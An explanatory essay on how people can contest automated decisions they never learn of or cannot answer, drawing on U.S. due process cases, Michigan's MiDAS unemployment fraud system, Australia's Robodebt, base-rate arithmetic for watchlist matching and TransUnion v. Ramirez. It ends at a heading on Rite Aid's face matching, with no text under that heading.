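# Contesting AI decisions about people who cannot take part

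## What contesting a decision requires, and when the affected person cannot do it

To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone who can change it. The affected person, whom the decision is about, can do this, or someone else can do it for them. Governments have long relied on such challenges to catch official mistakes, but this works only if the affected person knows about the decision and can reply. Computers now make or influence many decisions about people who don't know or can't reply, because nobody tells them, nobody can reach them, or officials fear what they would do if warned.

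Michigan law, in line with a federal rule, bars "fleeing felons" from welfare. *Contestability*, a set of lecture slides by the Columbia University computer scientist Bellovin, describes how a state database wrongly showed outstanding felony warrants against Walter Barry and several others, and the state refused them assistance. They sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor because the state had denied them due process, the fair procedure a government owes a person before or after taking away liberty, property or life.

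A computer had listed Barry as a fugitive in a database before the state refused his request, presumably without his knowledge. He found out because of the refusal. If officials had used the entry only to decide whom to watch more closely, they would not have refused him anything, and he might never have learned of it.

### The parts of a challenge

For a challenge like Barry's, the person needs notice that a decision is planned or has been made, with enough detail to answer it. They also need the reasons for the decision and a chance to reply to them. Someone who is independent of the first decision and has the power to reverse it must consider the reply.

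Most of these parts appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a suit by New York City residents whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. After they sued, the city adopted a fairly generous procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. The recipient then received a letter with the reasons for ending the payments, and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and could submit a written statement in support. Anyone who lost the review could still have a full hearing later, and would receive back pay if they won.

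The Court found this inadequate because the recipient could not appear in person before the deciding official, or question adverse witnesses, until after the money had stopped. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the opportunity to reply has to suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people who will use it. Most recipients could not write effectively and could not pay someone to do it for them. The caseworker could not safely speak for them either, because caseworkers had usually gathered the facts against them. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the original determination. The hearing also had to come before payments stopped, since an eligible recipient may have nothing to live on while waiting.

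The Court had little need to discuss the power to reverse, because a welfare official plainly had it. But that power can fail in less obvious ways. Chicago let drivers appeal a parking fine of at most $100 to a court that charged $200 to file the case. In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), the federal judge Richard Posner called that remedy illusory, although he upheld the city's procedure on other grounds.

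The other requirements for contesting a decision are mostly useless without notice. Justice Jackson wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950) that a right to a hearing "has little reality or worth unless one is informed". Work on contestable AI also starts with notice. The recommendations in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which followed a workshop on automated government decisions, begin with notice as a prerequisite. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, found that the possibility to contest is among the safeguards many legal systems share. Both works focus on people whom an agency can inform.

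### Unaware, absent, hostile

A person is unaware when they receive no notice of the decision, although somebody could have sent it. The agency may have seen no need to send notice, or the law may not have required it. This is the easiest condition to fix, since a letter is often enough. Until the person is notified, even a good appeals office may receive no appeal.

A person is absent when notice cannot reach them or cannot help them because they are missing, in detention, abroad without an address, or dead. Sending more letters does not help much, so somebody else has to respond for them. If the person has died, a reversal may come too late to restore what they lost through the decision.

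In the hostile condition, notice would defeat the purpose of the decision. Posner (1982) gives two examples in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*: a boat that officials suspected of carrying contraband, which the owner could have moved out of reach after a warning, and an illegally parked car, which the owner would drive away. An abandoned car is different because nobody is about to move it, and Milwaukee decided it could accept a rule requiring notice to the owner first.

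"Hostile" describes what officials expect of the person, and they can be wrong. An honest boat owner gets no more warning than a smuggler. Officials often withhold notice because of the same allegation that a hearing would test, which makes this condition the hardest to police. Withholding notice does less harm where the allegation is easy to check. Posner thought illegal parking was such a case, since officers rarely get it wrong and the owner usually loses the car for only a few hours.

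| Part of a challenge | Unaware | Absent | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Possible, but nobody gives it | Goes out, if at all, to someone who cannot receive or use it | Officials hold it back until they have acted, sometimes for good |
| Reasons | May sit unread in a file | May sit unread in a file | Officials may hide them too, if they reveal sources or methods |
| Chance to answer | Gone until the person finds out | Gone, unless someone answers for them | Gone beforehand, but can return later |
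| Independent decider | Available, with no case to hear | Hears one side | Hears one side, at least at first |
| Power to reverse | Unused | May come too late | Still useful if the harm is reversible |

All of these conditions can apply to one person at once, such as someone whom officials have secretly listed as a danger and who has since left the country. Removing one condition leaves the others in place.

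### A guardian for people nobody had told

*Mullane* is unusual among leading cases on notice because the people affected were missing from the courtroom. In January 1946 a New York trust company, Central Hanover, set up a common fund to invest the money of many small trusts together. During the first accounting period 113 trusts took part, with nearly $3 million between them. State law allowed the company to ask a court to approve its accounts, and approval ended every beneficiary's right to sue over how it had managed the fund in that period. There were many beneficiaries, and some lived outside the state. The company notified them of the court case only through a notice in a local newspaper, which listed the trusts but did not name the beneficiaries.

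The court appointed Kenneth Mullane as special guardian and attorney for everyone, known or unknown, who had an interest in the fund's income. It appointed a second guardian for everyone with an interest in the principal. No one else appeared. Mullane objected that the notice to the people he represented was inadequate, and he took that objection to the Supreme Court.

He won in part. In *Mullane*, the Supreme Court accepted the newspaper notice for beneficiaries whose interests or addresses the company did not know, because nothing practicable was likely to work better. It also excused the company from investigating people whose interests were remote or conjectural. But it held that the people the company regularly sent income to were entitled to at least an ordinary letter, since the company had their names and addresses. "Process which is a mere gesture is not due process," Justice Jackson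 wrote. Justice Burton dissented and would have left the matter to the state's discretion.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the same position in later cases. In a railroad bankruptcy, it called newspaper notice "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for actual notice. In a case about compensation for land that a public authority was taking, Justice Black likewise found newspaper notice insufficient where direct notice was possible.

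Jackson's opinion also gives reasons to be wary of guardians. The trust company normally looked after the beneficiaries' interests, but in the accounting it became their adversary, and nobody required the guardian to contact the people he represented, or apparently expected him to. His fees could come out of their money, for a contest that they knew nothing about and that might achieve nothing. A guardian can speak for an absent person, but he lacks the facts that only that person has. Those facts may not matter much in a dispute over one company's accounts, but they could be most of the case when the dispute is over whether a particular man is the fugitive in a database.

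*Mullane* is also hard to carry over to individual judgments. The Court tolerated the loss of some letters because all the beneficiaries wanted an honestly run fund, so an objection by any one of them would help them all. With individual judgments, one person's successful objection may not help anyone else. If another applicant proves that the database confused them with a wanted person, Barry's entry stays the same unless someone takes that error as a reason to check the rest.

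### What a safeguard is worth

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), six years after *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the right to a hearing before benefits stop. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to say that it thought his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed one point in writing, and his benefits stopped that summer. He could have had a hearing later, with full back pay if he won, but a final decision took more than a year. He sued, claiming a right to a hearing before his benefits stopped.

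The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. Justice Powell's opinion set out three factors that still govern the question in American law:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguards would cost.

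Powell thought that disability cases depended mostly on medical reports, which can be assessed well enough in writing, and that a disabled worker was likely to be less desperate than someone on welfare. He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who ran the programme.

Posner, in *Sutton*, turned the factors into something close to a formula. The benefit of a safeguard is the value of what the person stands to lose, multiplied by the probability that an error will destroy it if the safeguard is missing. In slightly fuller notation, let V be the stake, p₀ the probability of a wrongful loss under the present procedure, p₁ the probability with the safeguard added, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth adding if

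(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

Posner conceded that people can rarely put real numbers into this balancing, and Powell himself wrote that more was at issue than an ad hoc weighing of costs against interests. But Posner did once try, in *Van Harken*, where Chicago drivers wanted the officer who wrote the ticket to attend the hearing. He took an average fine of $55 and supposed that the officer's presence would cut the chance of a wrong finding from 5% to 2.5%, a benefit of about $1.38 per driver. He counted the cost as two hours of an officer's time per appearance, or 134,000 police hours a year across the city. The benefit would exceed the cost only if an hour of police time cost less than 69 cents.

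The formula gives a strange result when the affected person may be unreachable, because the harder people are to reach, the weaker the case for writing to them. Suppose an agency's software stops payments of $2,000 and is wrong 8% of the time. If the agency writes to each person, waits two weeks and keeps a reviewer free, the error rate among people who get the letter drops to 3%. This costs $60 per case, whether or not anyone replies. The benefit is 0.05 × $2,000, or $100, so the agency should do it. If only a share r of the letters arrive, the benefit falls to r × $100, which is less than the cost when r is below 60% and zero for someone the agency can never reach.

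Weighing the cost of a hearing against the errors it prevents gives the people who are hardest to reach the weakest claim to one, although the software is just as likely to be wrong about them, and perhaps likelier, since they have had no chance to correct their records. The same comparison can still justify a review of their files. Suppose a reviewer who rechecks the file without hearing from anyone costs $30 a case and lowers the error rate from 8% to 6%. If each error costs $2,000, the review is worth $40 a case, whether or not the person has a working address. For people who would never have come to a hearing, such a review can be better value even if it removes fewer errors than a hearing does when people attend.

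Hostility adds to the cost of a hearing, C. In Milwaukee, the cost of a hearing before the tow included losing the ability to tow, because an owner who got a warning would soon move the car. When officials say that notice would defeat the purpose, they are in effect claiming that C is very large, and the court often has only their word for it.

The numbers that go into the formula also depend on people speaking up. In *Mathews* the two sides argued over how often the agency was wrong. The proposed rates ranged from 58.6%, the share of reconsidered decisions that officials reversed when the claimant appealed further, to 3.3%, the share of all terminations reversed, leaving out the quick early reversals. Including those raised the figure to 12.2%. Powell treated such statistics as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. A more basic problem is that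 each figure counts an error only if somebody complained about it, so a system whose subjects never find out about its errors will show a reversal rate of zero, however many it makes.

It is also hard for outsiders to see what a person stands to lose. Powell's majority considered a temporary loss of benefits limited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed to an indication in the record that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not have undone much of that harm. The Court could discuss it only because Eldridge was able to bring the case.

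Automation may already have shifted the *Mathews* balance in ordinary welfare cases. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* both come from a time when a caseworker or a medical team made the first judgment. *Adaptable Due Process*, an article in a University of Pennsylvania law journal, argues that courts may need to weigh the *Mathews* factors again because recipients find automated eligibility decisions hard to challenge and, after cuts to legal aid, are unlikely to have a lawyer.

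### Whether a hearing is only a way to catch mistakes

Under the formula, a hearing has no value beyond the errors it prevents. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, objected at once, arguing in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976) that the Court had attended to questions of technique at the expense of questions of value. He later included the objection in a book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*, which Cass (1986) summarised and criticised in a review.

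Mashaw calls the accuracy view the "model of competence". Under this model, a procedure should limit the total harm from errors, which depends on how many errors it produces and how much harm each one does. Mashaw had two main objections. First, applying the model seriously takes an enormous amount of information about what procedures do and what people care about. Second, legislatures can usually get that information more easily than courts can, so judges who accept the model always have a reason to defer to the legislature's choice.

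His alternative begins with respect for the individual. People have a claim to decisions that they can understand, that rest on reasons and that treat like cases alike, because without such decisions they cannot plan their lives or think of themselves as responsible agents. Its core principle is that the state must not subject anyone to another person's will. Accuracy still matters on this view, but as part of respecting people, since an arbitrary decision is a kind of disrespect.

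The dignity view also has problems, and Mashaw admitted them. He offered no algorithm for deciding cases. In Cass's account, one person's claim to respect has to compete with other people's, there is no obvious way to weight them, and it is unclear that a hearing always shows more respect than a majority vote. Cass thought Mashaw's attempt to turn dignity into workable rules was the least successful part of the book.

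When Brennan wrote about dignity in *Goldberg*, he meant what welfare payments do for the poor more than what a hearing does for them. Jackson came closer to describing what a hearing does for a person in *Mullane*, when he said that someone who has notice can "choose for himself whether to appear or default, acquiesce or contest". A guardian can argue well and even win, but he cannot make that choice for someone who has never heard of him.

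On the accuracy view, if nobody can be heard, the loss is practical, and an agency can make up for it with any other check that removes as many errors. If random rechecks of files caught more mistakes than hearings did, the agency could drop the hearings, even for people it could reach. Reviewing a decision about someone who has died would be worthwhile mainly for its effect on survivors and on the next case.

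On the dignity view, a person who cannot take part loses something the state owed them, and no audit replaces it, even if the decision was right. Someone whom officials judged correctly but in secret may still have a complaint. Mashaw names two protections against subjection to another's will, consent and general, impersonal rules, and only consent needs the person to be present. So an agency can still apply a published rule, write down its reasons as though the person were going to read them, and tell the person once it becomes possible. An agency that looked only at error rates might skip these steps.

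The accuracy view seems the better guide to where a limited budget for checking should go. But telling someone about a correct decision prevents no error, so we need the dignity view instead to judge how long officials may keep a secret once secrecy no longer serves a purpose.

### What can stand in for notice and a prior hearing

American courts have never treated a hearing in advance as the only acceptable procedure. Brennan listed exceptions in *Goldberg* itself, among them the seizure of spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins, where officials may act at once and hear the owner later. The main alternatives are these:

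- A hearing afterwards: officials act first and hear the person later, as with Milwaukee's towed cars, and in a later towing case the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a wait of 27 days.
- Delayed notice: officials keep quiet while secrecy serves its purpose, then tell the person what they did and why.
- A representative: someone argues for the missing person, as Mullane did, or as a special advocate does, a security-cleared lawyer who sees secret evidence that the client may not.
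- An independent complaints body: an office outside the agency investigates complaints and can read files that the person complaining cannot.
- An audit without a complaint: reviewers recheck decisions drawn by chance, whether or not anyone has objected.
- Compensation: the authority pays for the harm once an error comes to light, much as disability claimants who win receive back pay.

Hearings after the decision, complaints bodies and compensation usually depend on someone learning of the decision and coming forward. Delayed notice can tell the person about it, provided the secrecy ends while they are still alive and reachable. If the person will never find out, the remaining options are an audit or a representative whom a court appoints without being asked. Auditors know only what the file contains about the person, so they will miss mistakes that only that person could have pointed out.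 But they can estimate how often a system makes mistakes about people who never complain, which cannot be estimated from appeals.

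## Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud among people who had drawn unemployment benefits. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged and recorded fraud if no answer came. The agency later reviewed findings that nobody had appealed, but only after it had taken money from thousands of people. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 such findings and reversed about 70% of them.

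The agency was short of money when it ordered the system. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to configure MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, to advise on policy and manage the project. CSG wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

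### From a data mismatch to a seized tax refund

Five people whom the agency had accused of fraud later sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court's December 2020 ruling in the case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes the process in detail.

A case began with a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed. Some discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by the quarter but people claimed benefits by the week. On CSG's advice, the agency spread earnings evenly across the quarter when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread evenly, her pay is $600 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The agency's notice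 to one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

MiDAS then sent the questionnaire to claimants' accounts on the agency's website if they had agreed to "go green", and by post if they had not. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so many claimants had since found work and had no reason to log in. According to a 2018 ruling in the same case, on vLex, some questionnaires went to dormant accounts and others never went out.

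People had 10 days to reply online and 14 days on paper. The form opened with a vague line about a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" and gave no reason for the suspicion. It also included no warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The agency's older form had included that warning, and CSG had advised keeping it.

If a claimant did not reply by the deadline, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. For claimants who did reply, certain multiple-choice answers produced a fraud finding even if they also denied any intent, because MiDAS was not programmed to distinguish lies from mistakes. Grant Bauserman and his former employer both answered their questionnaires and wrote that he had not been working there at the time. The agency still decided that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme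 Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019).

The claimant was then supposed to receive two notices with the same title and form number, along with a list of the money due. One notice explained the overpayment, and the other announced the fraud finding without giving reasons. The list included a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. For Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, the amounts were $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

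She had 30 days to appeal. People with a good reason could appeal late, but the notices did not mention this. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the person did not pay, it had the federal and state tax authorities divert their refund. If that was not enough, the agency garnished wages, which required the employer to hand over up to a quarter of the person's disposable earnings from each paycheck. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, testified that she first learned of the finding against her when her 2015 tax refund went to the agency.

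### How many of the findings were wrong

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that 2,571 people in that group were due refunds totaling $5.4 million. Carr and others have since applied the 93% rate to the whole system, which is too broad. A federal appeals court also relied on the figure, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that their only sources for it were news articles.

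The full review came out in August 2017, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings under review | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First batch, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer opened the case, then an investigator took it | 22,589 | 44% |
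| All findings without an appeal, August 2017 | 62,784 | 70% |

SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, put the total at 43,928 reversed findings. The agency promised $20.8 million in refunds, and WKAR (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Estimates of how many people the agency wrongly accused range from about 37,000 (Gorchow, 2017, *On Unemployment Fraud Debacle, Snyder Has Said Little*) to 40,000 (Michigan Public, 2022, and most later accounts).

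In most of the reversals, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so MiDAS was better at spotting overpayments than these percentages suggest. It was very bad at establishing intent, and a finding of intent raised a debt of $7,095 to $34,475.

The agency had to reverse almost half of the findings in which an investigator had a part. That rate was lower than the rate for fully automated findings, but we can't tell how much the investigators' involvement helped. Staff could use the same decision rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud, and the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.

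Appeals caught few of these errors. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that had gone through an appeal, about 7% of the total. A review of MiDAS that looked only at appeals would have missed nearly 44,000 wrong findings.

### Notice that never arrived

The agency could say that it had followed its rules. It sent notices to the address or account that each claimant had chosen, and claimants had agreed to keep their address current or to check their account. Arkansas raised a similar defense in *Jones v. Flowers*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2006.

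Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Little Rock after separating from his wife. When he paid off the mortgage, the lender stopped paying the property tax, and nobody else paid it. The state sent a certified letter to the house warning him that it would sell the property. No one was home to sign for it, and the post office returned it marked "unclaimed". A second letter came back the same way. The state then sold the house to Linda Flowers for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its market value, and Jones found out when she tried to evict his family.

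The Court ruled for Jones, five votes to three, even though he had broken a state law by not updating his address and certified mail is normally good enough. Chief Justice Roberts compared the state to an official who watches the postman drop a stack of letters down a storm drain and does nothing. A sender who learns that a notice did not arrive must take further reasonable steps, if any are practicable, before taking the property. The state could have sent an ordinary letter, which needs no signature, or posted a notice on the door. It did not have to search for a new address in the phone book.

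Michigan had this kind of warning about some claimants. Davison's overpayment notice came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She phoned the agency in December and gave a new address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire, and two weeks later it mailed her a fraud finding. Kristen Mendyk had also moved, and several of the agency's letters to her came back between late 2014 and 2016, while it was seizing her wages and tax refunds. In October 2016 it reconsidered her case and mailed the result, which also came back.

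The rule in *Jones* is weaker for online accounts, because an unread message is not returned to the sender. But the agency's system logged every visit to an account, and the defendants later used those logs in court to argue that the plaintiffs must have seen the notices. Someone had opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. The agency could have checked the logs before it treated silence as fraud. If nobody had opened an account, that was strong evidence that the person had not read the notices, though a visit does not prove that they had.

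In a March 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the questionnaire was inadequate even for people who read it, because they could not tell what they were accused of doing. Adding a reason to the form would have cost the agency very little. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had listened.

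### The lawsuits

Bauserman sued the agency in a Michigan court in September 2015, a few weeks after it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. He sought damages on behalf of everyone in his position. State law gave people only six months to file a claim, or notice of one, after "the event giving rise to the cause of action". The choice of event matters greatly for people who learn late of a decision against them, and the three courts that considered the question chose different events.

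- The trial judge started the clock when the agency cancelled its fraud finding.
- The Court of Appeals started it at the original notice. A person who never saw that notice could have lost the right to sue before learning there was anything to sue about.
- The Michigan Supreme Court, in 2019, started it when the state first took money.

The last rule is better for people who missed their mail, since they will probably notice a missing tax refund. But the time limit starts whether or not they understand why the money was taken. Karl Williams joined the suit in October 2015, which was too late because the agency had begun taking his wages by May 2014. Everyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman filed, was also too late. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date. Most of those people would have had to sue while the agency was still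 using the system and defending it.

Federal law gave the *Cahoo* plaintiffs longer to sue, three years from when they knew or should have known of the injury. The defendants argued that Mendyk had sued too late, but the judge left the question for trial because it was unclear when she had found out about the injury.

The agency had already returned what it took from Bauserman, and the second dispute in his case was whether the state could also owe damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that it could. Justice Cavanagh's majority opinion reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is no right, so courts may award damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The appeals under the benefits law were not an adequate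 remedy because they covered decisions about benefits, while the plaintiffs were challenging how the state had taken their property. Justice Viviano, dissenting, thought only the legislature could create such a claim.

Three months later the state settled for $20 million. State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had cut the number of people who could be paid. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) gives a final count of 8,205 people who qualified, 3,206 of whom filed a claim. After an estimated $6.6 million in lawyers' fees and some other costs, about $13.2 million was left. Everyone who had filed was to get more than the state had taken from them. In addition, 969 people were to get a further award, averaging $4,131, for hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy.

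About 60% of the people who qualified got nothing from the settlement because they had not sent in a claim. Some may have seen the notice and not bothered. But the state had wrongly punished people for not answering, and it was again relying on them to answer, even though the mediator had records of who was affected and how much the state had seized.

The federal case went worse for the accused. In 2019 the appeals court let it go ahead and rejected the officials' attempt to blame the software. "MiDAS did not create itself," the judges wrote. By 2023 only four plaintiffs were left, and the same court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the evidence by then showed that all four had stopped drawing benefits before the agency accused them. *Goldberg* protects people from losing benefits they are still receiving, and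 no earlier case had clearly covered an accusation about past benefits where the person could appeal and had months or years before any seizure. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with what happened to people whose accounts were dormant, since a long delay before seizure protects only someone who knows that the time to appeal is passing.

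### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale, in a scheme the press called Robodebt. From 2016 its welfare agency compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. When the figures did not seem to match, the agency asked the person to explain, sometimes about pay from years earlier. If the person did not reply or could not find their payslips, the agency divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and charged them for the difference.

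The agency was supposed to prove that a debt existed, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove that it did not. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court of Australia that a debt it had raised this way against Deanna Amato was invalid. The same court approved a class settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021) and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

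Robodebt and MiDAS both filled a gap in the data by averaging, then treated silence as confirmation of the result. Robodebt did not usually accuse people of fraud, so the sums it demanded were smaller relative to the supposed debt. People who did not reply were still left with a debt nobody had checked against their actual pay.

### What to do when no answer comes

Silence is evidence of fraud only if people who committed fraud stay silent more often than people who did not. Suppose one in five flagged claimants really did commit fraud. If 90% of them ignore the questionnaire, and 80% of the innocent ignore it too because it went to an account they no longer use, the chance that a silent person committed fraud is

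0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

which is barely more than the 20% the agency started with. Now suppose that the agency counts only people who have opened the message, and that 70% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent among them still don't answer. The chance rises to about 47%. That is a good reason to investigate, but it would still be wrong more often than right as a finding of fraud.

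Courts attach conditions to default judgments, which are rulings against people who fail to answer a lawsuit. In U.S. federal courts, the plaintiff must first show that the papers were properly served. The judge can ask for evidence before ruling and can set the judgment aside later for good cause. If the missing defendant is on military service, the judge must appoint a lawyer for them before ruling. If the defendant is the federal government, the plaintiff must still prove the case. Michigan claimants had far less protection, and the notices did not mention their main protection, the late appeal.

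A system that sends out questions should therefore store "no answer" as a missing value, along with whether the message was returned, opened, or of unknown status. If a message is returned or unopened, the system should trigger another attempt by a different route. Before garnishing people's wages, Michigan could have tried to reach them through their employers, since an agency needs to know who employs someone to garnish their wages.

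If nobody can be found, the agency may still have to decide, and it can use the records it has. Payroll data may be enough to show an overpayment, but they can't show intent, so a fraud finding and its penalty should wait until a person has looked into it. Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer has found. According to the agency's account in Michigan Building Trades, trained staff now make the decision and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. This gives staff a lot of discretion over whether to contact anyone.

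The time limit for an appeal should run from when the person learns of the decision, and collection should stop while they contest it. Michigan was still collecting from people who were disputing overpayments long after it had switched off automatic fraud findings. In 2022 a state judge ordered the agency to stop, as WVPE's *Judge orders state to stop seizing allegedly-overpaid unemployment benefits* (2022) reported.

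The agency could also have found the problem early by checking a random sample of the people who had not answered. With an error rate of 85%, a hundred cases would have been enough to estimate it to within about seven percentage points. The reviewers would have had to phone claimants and employers instead of applying the agency's decision rules, because those rules treated every missing answer as fraud.

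## People wrongly matched to lists: TransUnion, Rite Aid and student visa records

Michigan's agency knew whom it was accusing, even when the accusation was false, but software that matches people to a list can pick the wrong person because two people share a name or look alike on a security camera. It can also pick the right person and lead officials to read far more into the list entry than it contains. In both cases, the person takes no part in the matching and usually has no reason to suspect it happened.

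Both mistakes occurred in three American cases. The credit bureau TransUnion marked thousands of customers as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used cameras that wrongly flagged shoppers as shoplifters. Immigration officials cancelled the records of thousands of foreign students after searching a police database.

### How an accurate matcher flags mostly innocent people

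Suppose a lender checks a million customers against a list of wanted people, and 20 of them are on it. The matching software flags 19 of those 20, but it also wrongly flags one in every 200 of the other customers, which produces about 5,000 false positives. The software is right about 99.5% of the customers, the sort of figure a vendor would quote. But only 19 of the roughly 5,019 people it flags are on the list, so a flagged customer has about a 0.4% chance of being a wanted person.

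The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the people checked who are really on the list. Call it b. Let s be the share of listed people the software finds, and f the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is really on the list is

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When listed people are rare, most flags are wrong if f is larger than b × s. In the example, f is 0.5% and b × s is 0.0019%, so f is about 260 times larger.

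Comparing dates of birth as well as names would greatly reduce the number of false matches. If it cleared 99% of them and kept all 19 true matches, about 50 innocent customers would remain flagged. A flag would still be wrong 72% of the time, but the lender would have 69 people to phone instead of 5,019.

Longer lists raise f because face-matching software compares each visitor with every face on the list, and each comparison can produce a false match. With 10,000 faces on the list and one false match per million comparisons, about 1% of innocent visitors will set off an alert. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would get about ten false alerts daily. If two listed people also set off alerts, ten of the day's twelve alerts would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to airline passengers checked against terrorist watchlists.

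### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. TransUnion, one of the large credit bureaus, sold a product that checked people against the list. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021), the company attached a "potential match" alert to the credit file of anyone whose name matched. The software compared only first and last names.

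In 2011 a car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw the alert and refused to sell him a car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez then asked TransUnion for his file, as federal law allows. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021), he argued that the first mailing left out the alert and the second left out the required summary of his rights. If the dealer had not told him about the alert, Ramirez would have had reason to think from the first mailing that his file was clean.

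Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar mailings over seven months. The outcome depended on whether TransUnion had also sent the alert to another business. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, it had done so for 1,853 of them, in credit reports sent during those months. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. A jury awarded damages to the whole class, and a federal appeals court agreed that all of them could sue.

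In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The question was standing, the rule that a person suing in federal court must show a concrete injury that the court can remedy. According to JD Supra's summary of the opinion, the injury must also be actual or imminent, and the defendant must be its likely cause. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found that the 1,853 had standing because TransUnion had told other businesses something damaging about them, a harm similar to defamation. He compared the alerts on the other 6,332, which had not been sent to any business, to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He added that nobody had shown that these people knew about their alerts, and that many would first learn of their injury when a compensation check arrived.

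His point has some force, since damages are meant to make up for harm, and a file nobody has read has not yet stopped anyone from buying a car. But it also means that not knowing about an error weakens a person's claim. Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have let the whole class sue because TransUnion had broken a duty it owed to each of them. The risk to the 6,332 was also fairly large. TransUnion had sent out reports for 23% of the class in seven months. If every file had the same chance each month of going to a lender, and the alerts stayed in place, about nine in ten would have gone out within five years. Real files would vary, because some people seldom apply for credit.

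Under the Court's ruling, someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm can still ask for an order preventing it, but they have to know that the alert exists.

Ramirez learned of his false alert by luck and sued on behalf of thousands of people who had not learned of theirs. His role was roughly that of Kenneth Mullane, the guardian who represented the trust beneficiaries. Since the ruling, a person who learns of a false alert can still sue for others in federal court, but cannot win damages for people whose alerts have not yet reached anyone else. People in secret surveillance cases face the same rule.

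### Rite Aid's face matching

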